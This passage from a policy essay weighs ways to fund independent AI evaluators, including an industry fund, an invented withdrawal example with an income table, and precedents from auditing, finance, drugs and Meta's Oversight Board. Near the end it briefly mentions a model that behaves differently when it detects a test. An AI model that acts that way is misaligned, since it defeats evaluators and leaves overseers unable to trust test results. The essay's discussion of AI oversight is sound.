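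Suppose the IVO reports that the model helps users plan cyberattacks, and the developer insists that the test was flawed. The reserve pays for a panel of other IVOs to examine the dispute, whereas under direct contracts another client would have to pay for a second opinion.

A fund can't give an evaluator access to a model, so Kalkar and colleagues propose adding an arbitration authority that can make binding decisions when a developer refuses a request. They also want "insufficient evidence" to be an acceptable finding. If a developer held back its records, the evaluator would then report that it couldn't judge the model, which is better for the public than a pass based on incomplete evidence.

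Under the scheme, the developer and the oversight body would get the full report, and a regulator or court would get it if the developer had to correct something. The public would get only a short statement of what the IVO tested, the overall result and its limits, and anonymous trends across many evaluations, so readers couldn't check the reasoning behind a particular verdict.

### The industry fund

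In July 2025, Tech Policy Press published a simpler plan by Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie. Leading developers would contribute 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. At the spending levels the article used, each company would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what the largest American companies pay their financial auditors. A company that spent $200 billion would owe $100 million.

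In both plans, the fund chooses and pays the evaluators. The Tech Policy Press article also proposes rotating evaluators, so that none works with the same developer for too long, and giving them a protected way to report interference. But developers would join this fund by choice. The article suggests that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could recruit the first members and supply the first money. The fund could therefore start without waiting for legislation, but a developer that disliked the evaluators' reports could leave.

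### An illustrative withdrawal

In this invented example, four developers, A to D, each spend $3 million a year on evaluations, which three evaluators, X, Y and Z, carry out. Under direct contracts, A gives all its money to X, and D gives all of its to Z. B pays $1 million to X and $2 million to Y. C pays $2 million to Y and $1 million to Z. Each evaluator therefore earns $4 million.

Z publishes a harsh report on D, and D withdraws.

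| Illustrative yearly income ($ million) | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct contracts before D withdraws | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Direct contracts after D withdraws | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Voluntary pooled fund after D withdraws | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Compulsory pooled fund, if D refuses to pay and the fund recovers the money | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under direct contracts, Z loses three quarters of its income and probably most of its staff. X and Y lose nothing, but they have seen that an evaluator can lose most of its income by annoying its main client.

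A voluntary fund loses the same $3 million but spreads the loss, so each evaluator has to cut its budget by a quarter. Z can survive that, and D can no longer punish Z alone. But X and Y have also lost money because of Z's report, and they may wish Z had been gentler. Evaluators in a voluntary fund could start pressuring each other without any developer asking them to.

D can't legally withdraw from a compulsory fund and owes the fee whatever Z writes. Because D paid in advance, the year's work can go ahead while the fund pursues next year's payment. The table leaves out the cost of running the fund. If the administrator kept 10% for its own expenses and the protected reserve, each evaluator would earn $3.6 million.

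Access remains a separate problem. Only the compulsory fund, with its arbitration authority, could make D show Z its next model.

### Precedents from other industries

Kalkar and colleagues borrow from several existing schemes, most of which support only part of their plan.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the firms that audit American public companies. Congress created it in 2002 after the Enron scandal and required public companies to fund it through a fee. A company that doesn't pay faces legal action. This is good evidence that a law can make an industry finance its own scrutiny for decades. But public companies still choose their auditors and pay them directly, so the PCAOB is not a precedent for letting a fund assign auditors. Brundage and colleagues use it only as a model for a body that would check the quality of AI audits and could withdraw an auditor's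 accreditation.

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) can order a "skilled person" review of a bank or other financial firm. The firm always pays, but the FCA can appoint the reviewer. This could work for AI without a pooled fund. A regulator that received a worrying report about a model could send in an evaluator and bill the developer. But the FCA can also let the firm appoint the reviewer, which brings back some of the conflict of interest. These reviews are also extra checks on particular firms, whereas the pooled fund would have to assign evaluators routinely.

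American drug companies have paid fees toward the government's review of their medicines since 1992. This arrangement is closer to the proposed fund than the PCAOB is, because a company can't take its application to a more lenient regulator. But the government agency that reviews drugs can keep them off the market, while an IVO would only supply evidence to others.

Meta's Oversight Board shows how far a company can go voluntarily to protect its overseers. Meta put $130 million, meant to last six years, into a trust that it can't revoke. Board members' contracts are with the trust, not Meta, and ending one requires the consent of separate trustees. This protects members from one angry executive. The Board has felt free enough to object to Meta's plans for Community Notes.

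However, the $130 million works out at about $22 million a year, and once it runs out the Board needs more from Meta. The company announced additional funding in May 2026. If Meta had refused, the trustees could have kept the contracts in force only until the money ran out. An AI company could set up a similar trust for its evaluators now. They would be safer than under yearly contracts, but they would still depend on one company to pay again before the money ran out.

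The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry both fund the Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution. The committees that oversee and review its research work independently of the sponsors. Adding some public money to an AI fund in the same way would make it harder for developers to weaken it by withholding money. However, the Institute studies pollution in general, which car makers may tolerate more easily than an AI developer would tolerate a report on its newest product.

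### Objections to the fund

A pooled fund could make evaluators dependent on its administrator instead of on a developer. In the example, X, Y and Z would all draw their entire income from the fund, and if the administrator favoured one style of evaluation, the others might disappear. Developers could influence the fund without bribery by offering technical advice on what each evaluation should cover, which Kalkar and colleagues allow. Many of the people qualified to sit on the committee would also have worked for developers. The IFCN's grant programme for fact-checkers has had similar difficulty finding experts with no stake in the outcome. Fixed terms, recusals, published accounts and outside income would reduce the danger. METR already receives enough money from philanthropy to survive a dispute with a fund.

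Licensing would give politicians some of the influence over verdicts that the Kamra judgments denied to India's government. California's agency must develop procedures for considering whether to suspend an IVO for conduct that "reasonably calls into question" its integrity, objectivity or competence. Officials could use that power against fraud, but they might also use it to punish an unwelcome report. Under the federal bill, one official appointed by the commerce secretary would grant and revoke licences, with advice from expert panels. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that the designating body could be outside government, like the American nonprofit that accredits engineering degrees. Illinois avoids the problem by not requiring licences, but this lets developers hire anyone who meets the Act's general test of competence.

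Developers will also object to the cost. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an industry complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft of the federal bill. This objection is weak for the largest companies, since 0.05% of capital spending wouldn't change any decision about building a data centre. It is stronger for a company just above Illinois's threshold. Brundage and colleagues warn that start-ups unable to afford even a light audit might not launch a product, which is a reason to keep revenue thresholds and sliding fees.

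The shortage of evaluators may be the hardest problem to solve with money alone. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) write in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that Illinois has required an audit by a profession that does not yet exist. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that specialist nonprofits and government institutes together had a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety of frontier models. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20 people. Rotating evaluators achieves little if only two firms can do the work, and an administrator has no more choice than a developer would if only one qualified firm bids.

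Large accounting firms could supply staff quickly, and Brundage and colleagues suggest that they partner with specialists. But a firm that learned the job by following a checklist might confirm that a company had filled in every form and fail to notice that its model behaved differently when it detected a test. The pooled fund would set aside grants for training and new evaluators, which should help over several years. Illinois's first audits are due in 2028, when California will have only just published its criteria for an IVO.
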